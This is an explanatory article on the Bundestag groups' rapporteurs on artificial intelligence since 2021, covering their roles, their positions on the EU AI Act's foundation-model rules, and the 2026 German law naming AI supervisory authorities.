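# The Bundestag parliamentary groups' rapporteurs on artificial intelligence since 2021

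## What does a group's rapporteur on AI do, and who has held the role since 2021?

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, settles most of the detail of its laws in committees, where a few members, called rapporteurs (*Berichterstatter*), take charge of each subject. Every parliamentary group (*Fraktion*), the organised body of one party's members, picks its own, so five or six people from competing parties work through a bill on artificial intelligence before the whole house votes on it. Since 2021 these rapporteurs have dealt mainly with two laws. The first is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The EU's institutions negotiated it, so the Bundestag could only press the German government on what position to take. The second is the KI-MIG, the German law of 2026 that names the authorities for the AI Act and sets their tasks, which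 the Bundestag could amend and pass itself.

Six groups sat in the parliament elected in 2021. The Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP governed together until November 2024. The Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU, which form one group), the far-right AfD and the socialist Die Linke were in opposition. In the election of February 2025 the FDP fell below the five per cent threshold and lost all its seats. CDU/CSU and SPD have governed since May 2025.

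### A standing assignment and a formal naming

Inside a group, "rapporteur" usually means a standing assignment. The group's working party on digital policy divides the field among its members, and one or two of them follow AI for the whole term, whether or not a bill is pending. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), a press statement of 18 January on the AI Act, lists Parsa Marvi and Armand Zorn each as "zuständiger Berichterstatter" (responsible rapporteur).

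In the narrower, formal sense, rapporteurs are responsible for a single bill or motion. The chair of the committee handling it names them, in practice choosing the members whom the groups put forward. They sign the committee's recommendation to the plenary and the accompanying report, and their task ends once the plenary has voted.

The same person usually does both jobs, but not always. On 8 November 2023 the Committee on Digital Affairs (which since 2025 also covers state modernisation) discussed a motion by Die Linke on the AI Act. Tobias Bacherle signed the resulting report, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), as rapporteur for the Greens. But Tabea Rößner spoke for them at the meeting, according to the verbatim extract in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). The other five rapporteurs each spoke for their own group.

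A spokesperson (*Sprecher*) speaks for a group on a whole policy field, such as digital policy, and is often not the group's rapporteur on AI. Jens Zimmermann was the SPD's spokesperson on digital policy. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2023) on a general digital policy motion names him, not Marvi, as the SPD's rapporteur, although the motion also demanded that the government recover its ability to act in the AI Act negotiations. Marc Biadacz signed that paper for the CDU/CSU, while Ronja Kemmer signed the ones on AI. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2024) on the EU's Data Act, a law on access to data, names Anna Kassautzki as the SPD's rapporteur. So a seat in the digital committee, or even the lead on digital policy, is poor evidence that a member handled AI.

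Kemmer also held the office of *Obmann* (*Obfrau* for a woman), which is easy to confuse with these roles. The holder manages a group's business in one committee and agrees agendas and hearings with the other groups. The post gives its holder influence over all the committee's work, including AI, but it isn't an assignment to a subject.

### How a bill or motion passes through their hands

The KI-MIG went through the full process. On 20 March 2026 the plenary debated the government's bill and referred it to the digital committee as lead committee, and to the interior, legal affairs, budget, labour and culture committees for advice. At this stage rapporteurs normally meet one another and officials from the responsible ministry, mostly behind closed doors. The groups choose experts for a public hearing, and afterwards the governing groups' rapporteurs negotiate changes to the bill. On the KI-MIG,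 CDU/CSU and SPD put their changes into one joint amendment and added a resolution, which contains requests to the government but does not change the law. The Greens filed their own resolution.

All six committees voted on 10 June 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) on the bill, the lead committee recommended the amended text with the votes of CDU/CSU and SPD, against those of AfD and Greens, while Die Linke abstained. Die Linke voted against the bill in the labour committee, so a group's rapporteur in the lead committee evidently doesn't determine how the group votes in every other committee.

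How much a rapporteur can do depends heavily on whether the group governs. In June 2026, the Greens complained that the coalition had filed its amendment to their motion at short notice and had taken up too little of the experts' advice, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). The CDU/CSU had similar difficulty when it was in opposition. Its motion on AI research went to the research committee on 28 September 2023 and stalled for half a year, until the group had to invoke its right to demand an interim report. The rapporteurs delivered that report on 10 April 2024. Two weeks later, the committee agreed to hold a hearing. It heard seven experts on 15 May and rejected the motion on 12 June. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung*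 (2024) gives these dates and the group's complaint about them.

Hearings are strictly timed. On 15 May 2024 the digital committee also held one, on its own initiative and before any German bill existed, about what the AI Act leaves to national law. The full transcript is the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024). Eight experts and a European Commission official spoke for five minutes each, and then each group, in order of size, had five minutes for both its questions and the answers. Die Linke had half that time because it had lost its status as a full parliamentary group after a breakaway in late 2023. Since answers count against a group's time, a long question leaves less time for the reply. In the November 2023 meeting, Petra Sitte of Die Linke had spent all three of her minutes on a speech, as was the custom in the research committee, and left the government no time to reply.

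The Bundestag's written report puts a rapporteur's committee remarks into indirect speech and attributes them to the group, without naming the speaker. When Kemmer objected in November 2023 that emotion recognition can help autistic children, the report attributed the point to "the CDU/CSU group". Marvi's remark that it was too early to name a German supervisory authority was likewise attributed to the SPD. Both the report and the record of the speeches are available for that meeting, and they match closely. Where only the report is public, its paragraphs are probably based on the rapporteur's words too, but a substitute may have spoken, as Rößner did for Bacherle.

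Rapporteurs also tend to open the plenary debate. The Bundestag's record of 13 October 2023 lists Kemmer, Marvi and Barbara Benkstein of the AfD as the first three speakers in a debate on two opposition motions about the AI Act.

The task is different for EU legislation because the Bundestag has no text of its own to amend. Article 23 of Germany's constitution lets the Bundestag adopt an opinion that the government must take into account when it negotiates in Brussels. Die Linke and the AfD each tried to get such an opinion adopted in 2023. Die Linke's motion failed in committee, where every other group voted against it.

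### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some practices outright and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, those used in ways the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Certain other systems have lighter transparency duties, and most remaining uses carry few obligations. Separate duties apply to foundation models, which are large models that can be put to many uses. The final text calls them "general-purpose AI models" and sets stricter rules for the most powerful. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models, while national authorities supervise AI systems. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether systems comply and can act against those that do not, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. The Act entered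 into force on 1 August 2024. Rößner, who chaired the digital committee, gave the original timetable at the Bundestag hearing: the bans apply after six months, the duties for general-purpose models after one year, most of the rest after two, and some high-risk rules only after three. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending law of 2026, has since postponed parts of that timetable.

Because of this division, the rapporteurs could only lobby their own government on foundation models, and only until the negotiators in Brussels finished in December 2023. They could choose the German authorities themselves, but that choice came two and a half years later, when mostly other people held the job.

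### The Enquete-Kommission of 2018 to 2020

Several of the members who dealt with the AI Act had learned the subject together on the Enquete-Kommission on AI, a study commission of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts that the Bundestag set up in 2018. Its full title included the phrase "social responsibility and economic, social and ecological potential", and its mandate was to recommend what the state should do. The commission submitted its final report, Drucksache 19/23700, on 28 October 2020. The industry association Bitkom (2020) welcomed it the same day as a mammoth work and a lasting reference. A general part deals with access to data, discrimination and risk, open questions in several fields of law, ethics, sustainability and research. Project groups then covered individual fields, beginning with the economy. The guiding idea was "human-centred" AI. Both parliamentary groups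 and individual experts attached dissenting opinions.

Ronja Kemmer was the CDU/CSU's Obfrau on the commission from September 2018 to October 2020, according to her CV (Kemmer 2026). Anna Christmann of the Greens and Petra Sitte were also members, but none of the five rapporteurs of 2026 was. The commission finished half a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so its members debated AI regulation in general before there was a concrete text to discuss.

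### The names

Committee reports formally name the rapporteurs. The digital committee issued three relevant reports in the parliament of 2021 to 2025. Two date from November 2023 and concern the AI Act: the report on Die Linke's motion (20/7419) and the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) on the CDU/CSU's motion (20/7583). The third, the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024), covers an AfD motion on open-source AI (20/10393). The research committee's report on the CDU/CSU's research motion (20/8414) names a partly different set of rapporteurs. In June 2026 the digital committee reported on the KI-MIG (21/4594), on the Greens' motion (21/2349) and, in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung* (2026), on a motion by Die Linke (21/4758).

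| Parliament | Group | Member | Exact title | Where the title appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | SPD | Parsa Marvi | zuständiger Berichterstatter | Group statements, 2023 |
| | | | Berichterstatter | 20/7419, 20/7583, 20/10393 |
| | SPD | Armand Zorn | zuständiger Berichterstatter | Group statements, 2023 |
| | CDU/CSU | Ronja Kemmer | Berichterstatterin | 20/7419, 20/7583, 20/10393 |
| | Greens | Tobias Bacherle | Berichterstatter | 20/7419 |
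| | Greens | Tabea Rößner | Vorsitzende und Berichterstatterin | 20/7583 |
| | Greens | Sabine Grützmacher | Berichterstatterin | 20/10393 |
| | Greens | Anna Christmann | Berichterstatterin | 20/8414 (research committee) |
| | FDP | Maximilian Funke-Kaiser | Berichterstatter | 20/7419, 20/10393, 20/8414 |
| | FDP | Maximilian Mordhorst | Berichterstatter | 20/7583 |
| | AfD | Barbara Benkstein | Berichterstatterin | 20/7419, 20/7583, 20/10393 |
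| | Die Linke | Petra Sitte | Berichterstatterin | 20/7419, 20/7583, 20/8414 |
| | Die Linke | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Berichterstatterin | 20/10393 |
| Since 2025 | CDU/CSU | Marvin Schulz | Berichterstatter | 21/4594, 21/2349, 21/4758 |
| | SPD | Carolin Wagner | Berichterstatterin | 21/4594, 21/2349, 21/4758 |
| | AfD | Robin Jünger | Berichterstatter | 21/4594, 21/2349, 21/4758 |
| | Greens | Rebecca Lenhard | Berichterstatterin | 21/4594, 21/2349, 21/4758 |
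| | Die Linke | Sonja Lemke | Berichterstatterin | 21/4594, 21/2349, 21/4758 |

Only the SPD's standing assignment is documented in the group's own statements. The group named Marvi as its rapporteur on AI in a statement of January 2023 and again in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023) of 14 June. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023), issued when the EU's negotiators reached agreement, gives the title jointly to Marvi and Zorn. Zorn signed none of the committee reports on AI in the table, where Marvi was the SPD's only rapporteur.

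Only the online encyclopedia article *Ronja Kemmer* gives Kemmer a standing title, calling her the group's "rapporteur on artificial intelligence". That is thin support, and her own CV lists the Obfrau posts but no such assignment. Still, she signed all three of the digital committee's reports and opened the plenary debate for her group, so the description is very likely right. The evidence for Benkstein is also that she signed all three reports. She seems to have sat under the name Barbara Lenk until 2023. Lenk, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) put forward the AfD's own AI Act motion, *Umsetzung deutscher Positionen im Rahmen der Trilog-Verhandlungen zur Verabschiedung eines europäischen Gesetzes* (20/7578), that July, and by October the AfD's speaker on it was Benkstein. The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023) records that the plenary sent this motion to the digital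 committee too, but no committee report on it has been found, so its formal rapporteurs remain unknown.

The other groups were less consistent. The FDP put forward Funke-Kaiser for most AI papers but Mordhorst for the CDU/CSU's motion. Die Linke moved from Sitte to Domscheit-Berg between November 2023 and May 2024. In those same months, the loss of group status left it with one full seat in the digital committee, which Domscheit-Berg took, and Sitte became the deputy. The Greens sent a different member each time, three in seven months, and no document gives any of them a standing title for AI. Bacherle and Rößner have about equal claims to being the Green rapporteur on the AI Act in those years.

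Many lists give Christmann as the Greens' lead on AI, which is fair for the years before 2021. She sat on the Enquete-Kommission and was the first signatory of the Greens' AI motion of November 2018, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Christmann, Janecek and colleagues, 2018). In January 2022, however, she took on two government posts while keeping her seat in parliament. She became the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, and the federal coordinator for aerospace. The digital committee's membership list of November 2023 includes her only as a deputy. She attended that month's debate on the AI Act as the ministry's guest and answered Benkstein's questions on the government's behalf, and Funke-Kaiser thanked her for the government's line on foundation models. By May 2024 she was no longer even a deputy member, but a month later she signed the research committee's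 report as the Greens' rapporteur on AI research. Christmann therefore did handle AI for the Greens after 2021, but as a matter of research policy, and on the AI Act she spoke for the government.

The research committee's other rapporteurs were Holger Mann (SPD), Thomas Jarzombek (CDU/CSU), Michael Kaufmann (AfD) and Ali Al-Dailami of BSW, which had split from Die Linke. Only Funke-Kaiser and Sitte signed AI reports in both committees.

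Most of these people no longer held the role after the 2025 election. Funke-Kaiser and Mordhorst left the Bundestag with the rest of the FDP, which is why the papers of 2026 list five rapporteurs and those of 2023 list six. Rößner, Bacherle, Sitte and Domscheit-Berg also left the Bundestag. In the SPD, Wagner took over the subject from Marvi and Zorn. Of the five current rapporteurs, only Wagner was already on the digital committee in the previous parliament. The same five names appear on all three reports, but this is weaker evidence of a settled team than the AI reports of 2023 and 2024 are for Marvi, Kemmer and Benkstein, because the committee dealt with all three papers on a single day.

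Ronja Kemmer rose to deputy chair of the CDU/CSU group in April 2025 and is responsible for research, technology, space, digital affairs and state modernisation, according to her CV. Schulz now signs the group's AI papers, which fall within Kemmer's area.

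## What did the rapporteurs want from the AI Act, above all for foundation models?

After the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the Council, in which the member states' governments sit, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The three institutions then negotiated the final text until December 2023 in talks called the trilogue. At first the rapporteurs in Berlin argued mainly about uses of AI, such as face recognition and the screening of job applicants. Foundation models became the main dispute only in 2023, after the US company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

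### Before ChatGPT: which uses count as high-risk?

In 2022 the Czech government, then chairing the Council, proposed a compromise that would have moved some systems out of the high-risk class. The German government objected, and Marvi backed the objection in a statement of 26 September, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022). Marvi warned that the change would give providers of risky applications a loophole. Marvi also wanted the law to make providers tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, for instance in a job application, and to have independent bodies check high-risk systems.

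Under the Council's position of December 2022, however, a system in a listed field would be exempt from the high-risk rules if its output had only an insignificant influence on the decision. Germany voted for this text but attached a statement about its remaining weaknesses, as the German federal government later told Die Linke in reply to written questions (Bundesregierung, 2023).

Six weeks after that vote, the SPD group published twelve points for the rest of the negotiation. In the group's statement of 18 January 2023, Marvi named three red lines: no social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), no emotion recognition and no biometric recognition in public spaces. Marvi also wanted to keep a broad definition of AI. Zorn wanted more uses classed as high-risk and said the Council's text, which the SPD-led government had approved, urgently needed improvement. Neither mentioned generative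 AI, which produces text or images.

Only some of these demands made it into the final Act. It bans social scoring and requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with a chatbot. But the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education, and the police may use real-time biometric identification in public for a few listed purposes. The Act still makes an exception for systems in high-risk fields that pose no significant risk, and most providers of high-risk systems may check their own compliance.

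### The Parliament's Article 28b and the two motions of July 2023

The Council had largely left generative AI out of its text and asked the Commission to study the matter first. The European Parliament instead added Article 28b, with binding duties for providers of foundation models. These providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and document their models well enough for other companies to build on them lawfully. Providers of generative AI would also have to disclose that content is AI-generated, guard against illegal output and summarise the copyrighted works in their training data.

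On the day of the vote, Marvi praised these duties in a statement by the SPD parliamentary group as binding rules that went beyond voluntary commitments and codes. Zorn urged the negotiators not to weaken the Parliament's text. Four months later, the German government, which included the SPD, was arguing for voluntary commitments.

The CDU/CSU responded on 4 July 2023 with motion 20/7583, *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023). The group accepted rules for foundation models but wanted documentation duties to apply only to very large developers, whom the EU would list according to clear criteria. It modelled this on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, which reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. Other developers should only have to follow the light rules for systems that are not high-risk. The group also wanted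 to delete the copyright duties because it considered the EU's copyright directive the right place for them.

This reflected a worry about dependence on foreign models. According to the motion, about 73 per cent of foundation models came from the United States and another 15 per cent from China. The figures come from a feasibility study for LEAM, an initiative to build large AI models in Europe, which the motion also asked the government to support.

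The motion's other demands concerned the Act as a whole. The CDU/CSU wanted a narrower definition of AI, centred on machine learning. The Council's and the Parliament's definitions also covered logic- and knowledge-based approaches, in which people write the rules that the software follows, so the group feared that the Act would cover conventional software. It also wanted to remove the environment as a criterion for high-risk systems, the mandatory assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and the high-risk classification of targeted job advertising.

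Lenk and colleagues filed the AfD's motion (20/7578) on the same day. Several of its 18 demands were meant to prevent over-regulation, by keeping risk classification affordable for companies other than the global digital ones and by leaving member states little room to add stricter rules. But the AfD also wanted to ban real-time biometric identification for surveillance and to extend the ban on social scoring to private companies. Like the Parliament, it wanted providers of generative AI to disclose the copyrighted data they had used for training. It wanted the Act to take effect after at most one year, whereas the Council's text provided for three.

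The Bundestag had planned to debate both motions on 7 July 2023 but took them off the agenda (Bundestag, *Abgesetzt*, 2023). It debated them on 13 October, less than two months before the trilogue ended.

### The debate of 13 October 2023

Kemmer began by demanding rules that firms can apply in practice. She argued that small companies and start-ups have no large legal departments to deal with the bureaucracy, and that well-known AI companies had said they would leave if the Act went too far. She also accused the coalition of being largely absent from the negotiations in Brussels.

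Marvi agreed that AI had great potential but spoke at length about the risks of generative AI. According to the Bundestag's record, he raised disinformation, discrimination, the spread of sensitive personal data, and the workers in poorer countries who have to look at traumatising content so that the models can filter it out. He then responded to the CDU/CSU motion's call for wider research exemptions by saying that OpenAI had also started as a non-profit research organisation and now dominated the market. He called the disclosure of copyrighted training data a first step, whereas the CDU/CSU wanted no copyright duties in the Act.

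Rößner, of the Greens, argued that regulation provides legal certainty, which she said many companies were asking for. When she called demands for deregulation anachronistic, Kemmer interjected that the CDU/CSU wanted the right regulation, not deregulation. Rößner also accused the AfD of wanting to abolish the high-risk class. This overstated the AfD's motion, which called only for regulators to take a system's specific application into account.

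Benkstein warned that an overcomplicated legal framework would slow the market while the United States and China supplied the leading products. However, she sided with the Parliament against the CDU/CSU on training data. Sitte, by contrast, saw loopholes in the draft for large technology companies, which might be able to judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. Public authorities, schools, small firms and non-profit organisations that build on those companies' models would carry more of the burden. She therefore wanted binding duties for the companies that supply the models.

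According to the Bundestag's summary of the debate, Funke-Kaiser accused the CDU/CSU of having missed generative AI altogether, saying that the national AI strategies it had helped to write did not even mention it. That criticism may be fair, but it applies almost as well to the coalition, whose government agreed in December 2022 to a Council text that largely left out generative AI.

The most consequential statement came from Michael Theurer of the FDP, a parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, who said that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI systems according to risk but that foundation models should face only self-regulation. Zorn explained that developers would make a voluntary commitment for the model itself, while the generative applications that companies build on it would fall into the Act's risk classes. He presented this as the government's position, alongside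 the Parliament's stricter one.

He then complained that the CDU/CSU's motion contained nothing on how to handle generative AI. That was wrong, at least for foundation models, which are the subject of four of the motion's demands. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU had a better case against the coalition. Theurer had just said that points in the motion were guiding the government in the trilogue, although every coalition speaker before him had attacked the motion. The coalition groups had also put forward no motion of their own.

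Part of the trouble was that three ministries shared responsibility for the AI Act. Justice and economics were formally in charge, while the digital ministry was supposed to negotiate in Brussels. During the debate, Funke-Kaiser interjected that the digital ministry was obviously negotiating, and Kemmer called back that the economics ministry saw it differently. The FDP led the justice and digital ministries, and the Greens led economics. The SPD, the largest governing party, led none of the three, which may help explain why its rapporteurs issued so many public statements.

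The government had been slow to commit itself. In late August it had told Die Linke only that it opposed classifying all generative AI as high-risk and was still examining which requirements would be proportionate. It had no agreed position on the disclosure of copyrighted training data.

### Self-regulation or binding duties?

In a joint paper that became public in November 2023, the German, French and Italian governments accepted binding rules for applications of AI but not for the foundation models underneath. For the models, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limits. They would face no sanctions at first, but these could be introduced later if developers broke the codes. Under the European Parliament's Article 28b, by contrast, the law would have set the duties, and authorities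 could have fined companies for ignoring them.

The rapporteurs made their recorded remarks that month on 8 and 15 November, before the paper became public, so they were discussing the government's line and not the paper's wording. On 8 November the digital committee discussed Die Linke's motion to have all foundation models classed as high-risk. According to the Bundestag's record, three groups objected to this for different reasons.

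Funke-Kaiser said that such a classification would make it impossible to develop foundation models in Europe. He thanked the government for its line. He also praised the code of conduct that the G7, a group of leading industrial democracies, had just agreed, and called this global approach the really important step. The FDP-Fraktion's *Chancen Künstlicher Intelligenz umfassend nutzen* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, also names the G7 as a suitable forum for uniform AI rules. The FDP was thus the group closest to the government's line.

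Kemmer argued that risk depends on how people use a model, so a blanket classification made no sense under the Act's logic. Rößner wanted a balanced and more flexible solution. She supported the proposals of the Greens in the European Parliament for duties graded by risk, much as in the Digital Services Act. The CDU/CSU and the Greens therefore both looked to the Digital Services Act as a template. They differed mainly over how much to require of developers below the top level, and over copyright.

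Marvi supported the Parliament's position on copyright that day but did not discuss how the Act should treat foundation models. Benkstein repeated the AfD's warning about the costs for small firms. Sitte asked the government at what point legal responsibility passes from the provider of a system like ChatGPT to its user, but did not get an answer.

A week later, when the committee voted on the CDU/CSU's motion, the group mentioned press reports that the government had joined France in opposing stricter regulation of foundation models. The Bundestag's report records no objection from the group to the government's position. But the CDU/CSU's motion went further than that position and would have put binding documentation duties on the largest developers. The SPD, Greens, FDP and Die Linke voted the motion down, and the AfD abstained. The FDP called many of its points important but said it neglected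 civil rights, above all on face recognition.

### What the Act requires of foundation models

On the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, the negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties. The lower tier covers nearly all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two of these duties.

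The upper tier applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training a model takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate models. Providers of models in this tier must also test them, including by simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The exemption for open-source models does not apply in this tier.

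| Group | What it wanted for foundation models in 2023 | How the final Act compares |
|---|---|---|
| SPD | Binding duties, disclosure of copyrighted training data | Close match |
| Greens | Binding duties graded by risk | Close match |
| FDP | The government's line of self-regulation, a global code of conduct | Codes exist, but with binding duties behind them |
| CDU/CSU | Documentation duties only for very large developers, no copyright duties | Extra duties for the most powerful models, but documentation and copyright duties for smaller ones too |
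| AfD | Disclosure of copyrighted training data, no prohibitive costs for small firms | Public summary of training content, some relief for small firms |
| Die Linke | All foundation models in the high-risk class | No such class for models |

The CDU/CSU got more of what it wanted outside the rules for foundation models. The environment did not become a criterion for classifying systems as high-risk, and the assessment of fundamental rights was kept only for public bodies and some private users. But targeted job advertising stayed in the high-risk class, and under the recitals, which explain the Act's articles, logic- and knowledge-based approaches still count as AI.

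The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later, and providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties, so part of the three governments' idea has survived, although the duties themselves are binding.

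### Who carries the burden?

The case for sparing smaller developers rests on cost. Documentation takes lawyers and engineers whom a start-up may not have, and Europe had few developers of foundation models to lose. In the Science Media Center's *Transkript AI Act Endspurt* (2024), however, an expert at a briefing on 25 January 2024 considered the burden no problem for large companies, and typically none for start-ups with top-level foundation models either, because developing such models is very expensive anyway. The expert did see a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized firms, especially those in high-risk fields such as medicine and education.

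This fits Kemmer's concern about firms without legal departments, but it is a weak argument for exempting the makers of models. Many of these small firms buy a model and build a product on it. If the product is high-risk, they have to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and to do that they need to know how the model works and how well it performs. The CDU/CSU recognised this in its motion, which says that documentation duties should enable buyers to meet their own obligations. But its threshold would have given that help only to customers of the largest developers. A clinic's software supplier that chose a smaller European model would have had no legal right to the same information and would have had to ask for it in its contract, which might have worked where developers were competing for customers.

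Sitte's argument that suppliers pass risk on to their customers is a strong case for imposing duties on models, but a much weaker one for putting all of them in the high-risk class. The same model can summarise minutes or help to select job applicants, and Die Linke's proposal would have imposed the full set of high-risk duties on its developer in either case. Funke-Kaiser gave no evidence for his prediction that this would end the development of foundation models in Europe, but the objection that the class would have been too broad does not depend on that prediction.

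It is less clear whether the requirements for the lower tier are sufficient. In the Science Media Center's *Transkript AI Act* (2023), a briefing on 7 December while negotiations were still under way, an expert said transparency and copyright rules alone would be too little for models below the most powerful ones.

### From the deal to the vote of 2 February 2024

Marvi and Zorn welcomed the agreement on 10 December. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's statement, they approved of the decision not to class all generative AI as high-risk and of the clear responsibilities along the supply chain. They noted that the negotiators had dropped self-commitment for foundation models in favour of stricter rules for models with systemic risk, and expected this to protect fundamental rights and strengthen trust. In effect, they were welcoming the defeat of their own government's proposal, though they did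 not say so. They regretted the lack of a complete ban on real-time biometric identification.

On 2 February 2024, the day the member states unanimously approved the Act, the two rapporteurs, Marvi and Zorn, wrote in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024) that they were relieved the government now stood united behind it, which suggests that the coalition had disagreed until shortly before. They argued that it would be disastrous to throw away the results of years of negotiation because of the compromises in them. In the national rules, they wanted to use the room the Act leaves for stricter protection at work and against biometric identification. They called the choice of a German supervisory authority one of their most pressing issues.

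## Who should supervise AI in Germany, and what did the rapporteurs get into the law?

The AI Act largely lets member states choose which authorities supervise AI, and Germany had three options. A single federal authority could gather scarce experts in one place and apply the Act uniformly. The regulators that already check medical devices, machines or banks know the products and the firms. The data protection authorities are independent of ministries and have experience protecting fundamental rights. Federalism complicated the choice because the Länder, Germany's sixteen states, normally carry out EU law themselves, and the constitution limits how far a federal authority may control their offices.

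### From the hearing of May 2024 to a missed deadline

Marvi and Zorn had already called the choice urgent when the digital committee held its hearing on 15 May 2024. But no bill had reached the Bundestag when the governing coalition broke up that November. The next government took office in May 2025 and missed the EU's 2 August deadline for naming the authorities. The new digital ministry, which had taken over the task, produced its draft only in September.

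In October the Greens filed a motion (21/2349), with Lenhard as first signatory, to speed things up. They wanted the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecoms and energy networks, to supervise AI and handle complaints, with enough staff from the day the law took effect. The plenary first debated the motion on 14 November. By then the Greens and the coalition hardly disagreed about the choice of agency and were arguing instead about its independence, resources and reach.

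The cabinet adopted its bill in February 2026 and sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, as particularly urgent. Unlike the ministry's draft, the bill made the Länder responsible for supervising AI in their own public bodies, a change that caused much of the later trouble.

### Who supervises what

The Bundesregierung's bill, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for every AI system not assigned to another body. There are many exceptions, and the Bundestag left most of them unchanged.

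| Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| Software that a private company uses to select job applicants | Bundesnetzagentur |
| The same software in a bank | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Credit scoring in that bank | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| AI built into a medical device or a toy | The authority that already checks such products |
| Face recognition used by the federal police | UKIM |
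| Face recognition used by the police of a Land | An authority chosen by that Land |
| A broadcaster's AI tools for journalism | An authority chosen by the Land |

The UKIM, an independent chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur, supervises the uses of AI that most affect fundamental rights: law enforcement, migration and border control, the courts and elections. Its members are the agency's president, who chairs it, and the two vice-presidents. It must report to the Bundestag every year. It may not review whether the police were entitled to use a high-risk system in an individual case.

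The agency also houses two other new bodies. The coordination and competence centre lends its experts to the other authorities and tries to get them to interpret the Act the same way. The central complaints office accepts complaints about any AI system, passes them to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one it is. The agency must also run at least one regulatory sandbox (*KI-Reallabor*), where companies can test AI systems under an authority's guidance. The law gives the data protection authorities no supervisory role of their own, but the other authorities must involve them when a case concerns data protection.

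The federal tax and customs authorities are an exception. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that one of them is using AI unlawfully in tax matters, it can act only with the finance ministry's consent. If the agency and the ministry have not agreed by the deadline the agency sets, the ministry takes over the case, even though the authority is subordinate to it.

### What the rapporteurs asked for in March 2026

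All five rapporteurs spoke at the first reading on 20 March, which is recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht, 66. Sitzung* (2026). Schulz backed the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority but wanted it to see itself as an enabler and to use AI throughout its own procedures. He also asked for more sandboxes, where start-ups could test their systems free of rules he considered tiresome, and said the CDU/CSU would look for hurdles to remove from the bill.

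Wagner wanted clear structures and an agency with enough resources. She noted that the cabinet had divided responsibility for high-risk systems more than the ministry's draft had, and said the SPD would examine this. Her colleague Johannes Schätzl asked more openly whether the Bundestag could combine procedures and avoid duplication. Wagner also cited a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents wanted independent bodies to test AI systems. This supports the bill less than it seems to, because the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, and the authorities named in the bill step in mainly afterwards.

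Jünger attacked the cost, which he put at 43 new posts and almost 50 million euros a year, and said none of the money would go to research or developers. His total matches the government's estimate of 49.0 million euros a year, of which 15.9 million fall on the federal level and 33.1 million on the Länder and municipalities. But he put the federal share too low, at just over 13 million, and counted only the posts at the Bundesnetzagentur. The federal office for information security (BSI) is to get another 13 posts, and two smaller federal bodies a total of 13.

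Jünger demanded that Germany do the absolute minimum that EU law requires. But that minimum already includes some of what he objected to, such as a central contact point and a sandbox. His criticism of the competence centre and the central complaints office has more force, because those were German choices. He also claimed that German authorities decide what counts as high-risk, but the AI Act itself lists the high-risk uses. He had a better point about the sandbox, because the agency was getting posts for it before the European Commission had set the detailed rules, when nobody could yet describe it precisely.

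Lenhard welcomed the Bundesnetzagentur's role but warned that the agency would become a bottleneck without enough staff. She said the bill lacked an advisory council with members from research, business and civil society, and a public register of where the administration uses AI. She argued that the register would also let authorities learn from one another. She wanted public benefit to be a criterion for admission to the sandboxes. The Greens' Franziska Brantner predicted that the sixteen Länder would each apply the Act differently, repeating what she called the disaster of Germany's data protection rules.

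Lemke devoted most of her speech to the harm AI can do. On supervision, she argued that the Act would stay toothless if companies only had to assess themselves and report on risks, and she called for real transparency about algorithms and training data. She did not mention the UKIM, which became her group's main objection in June.

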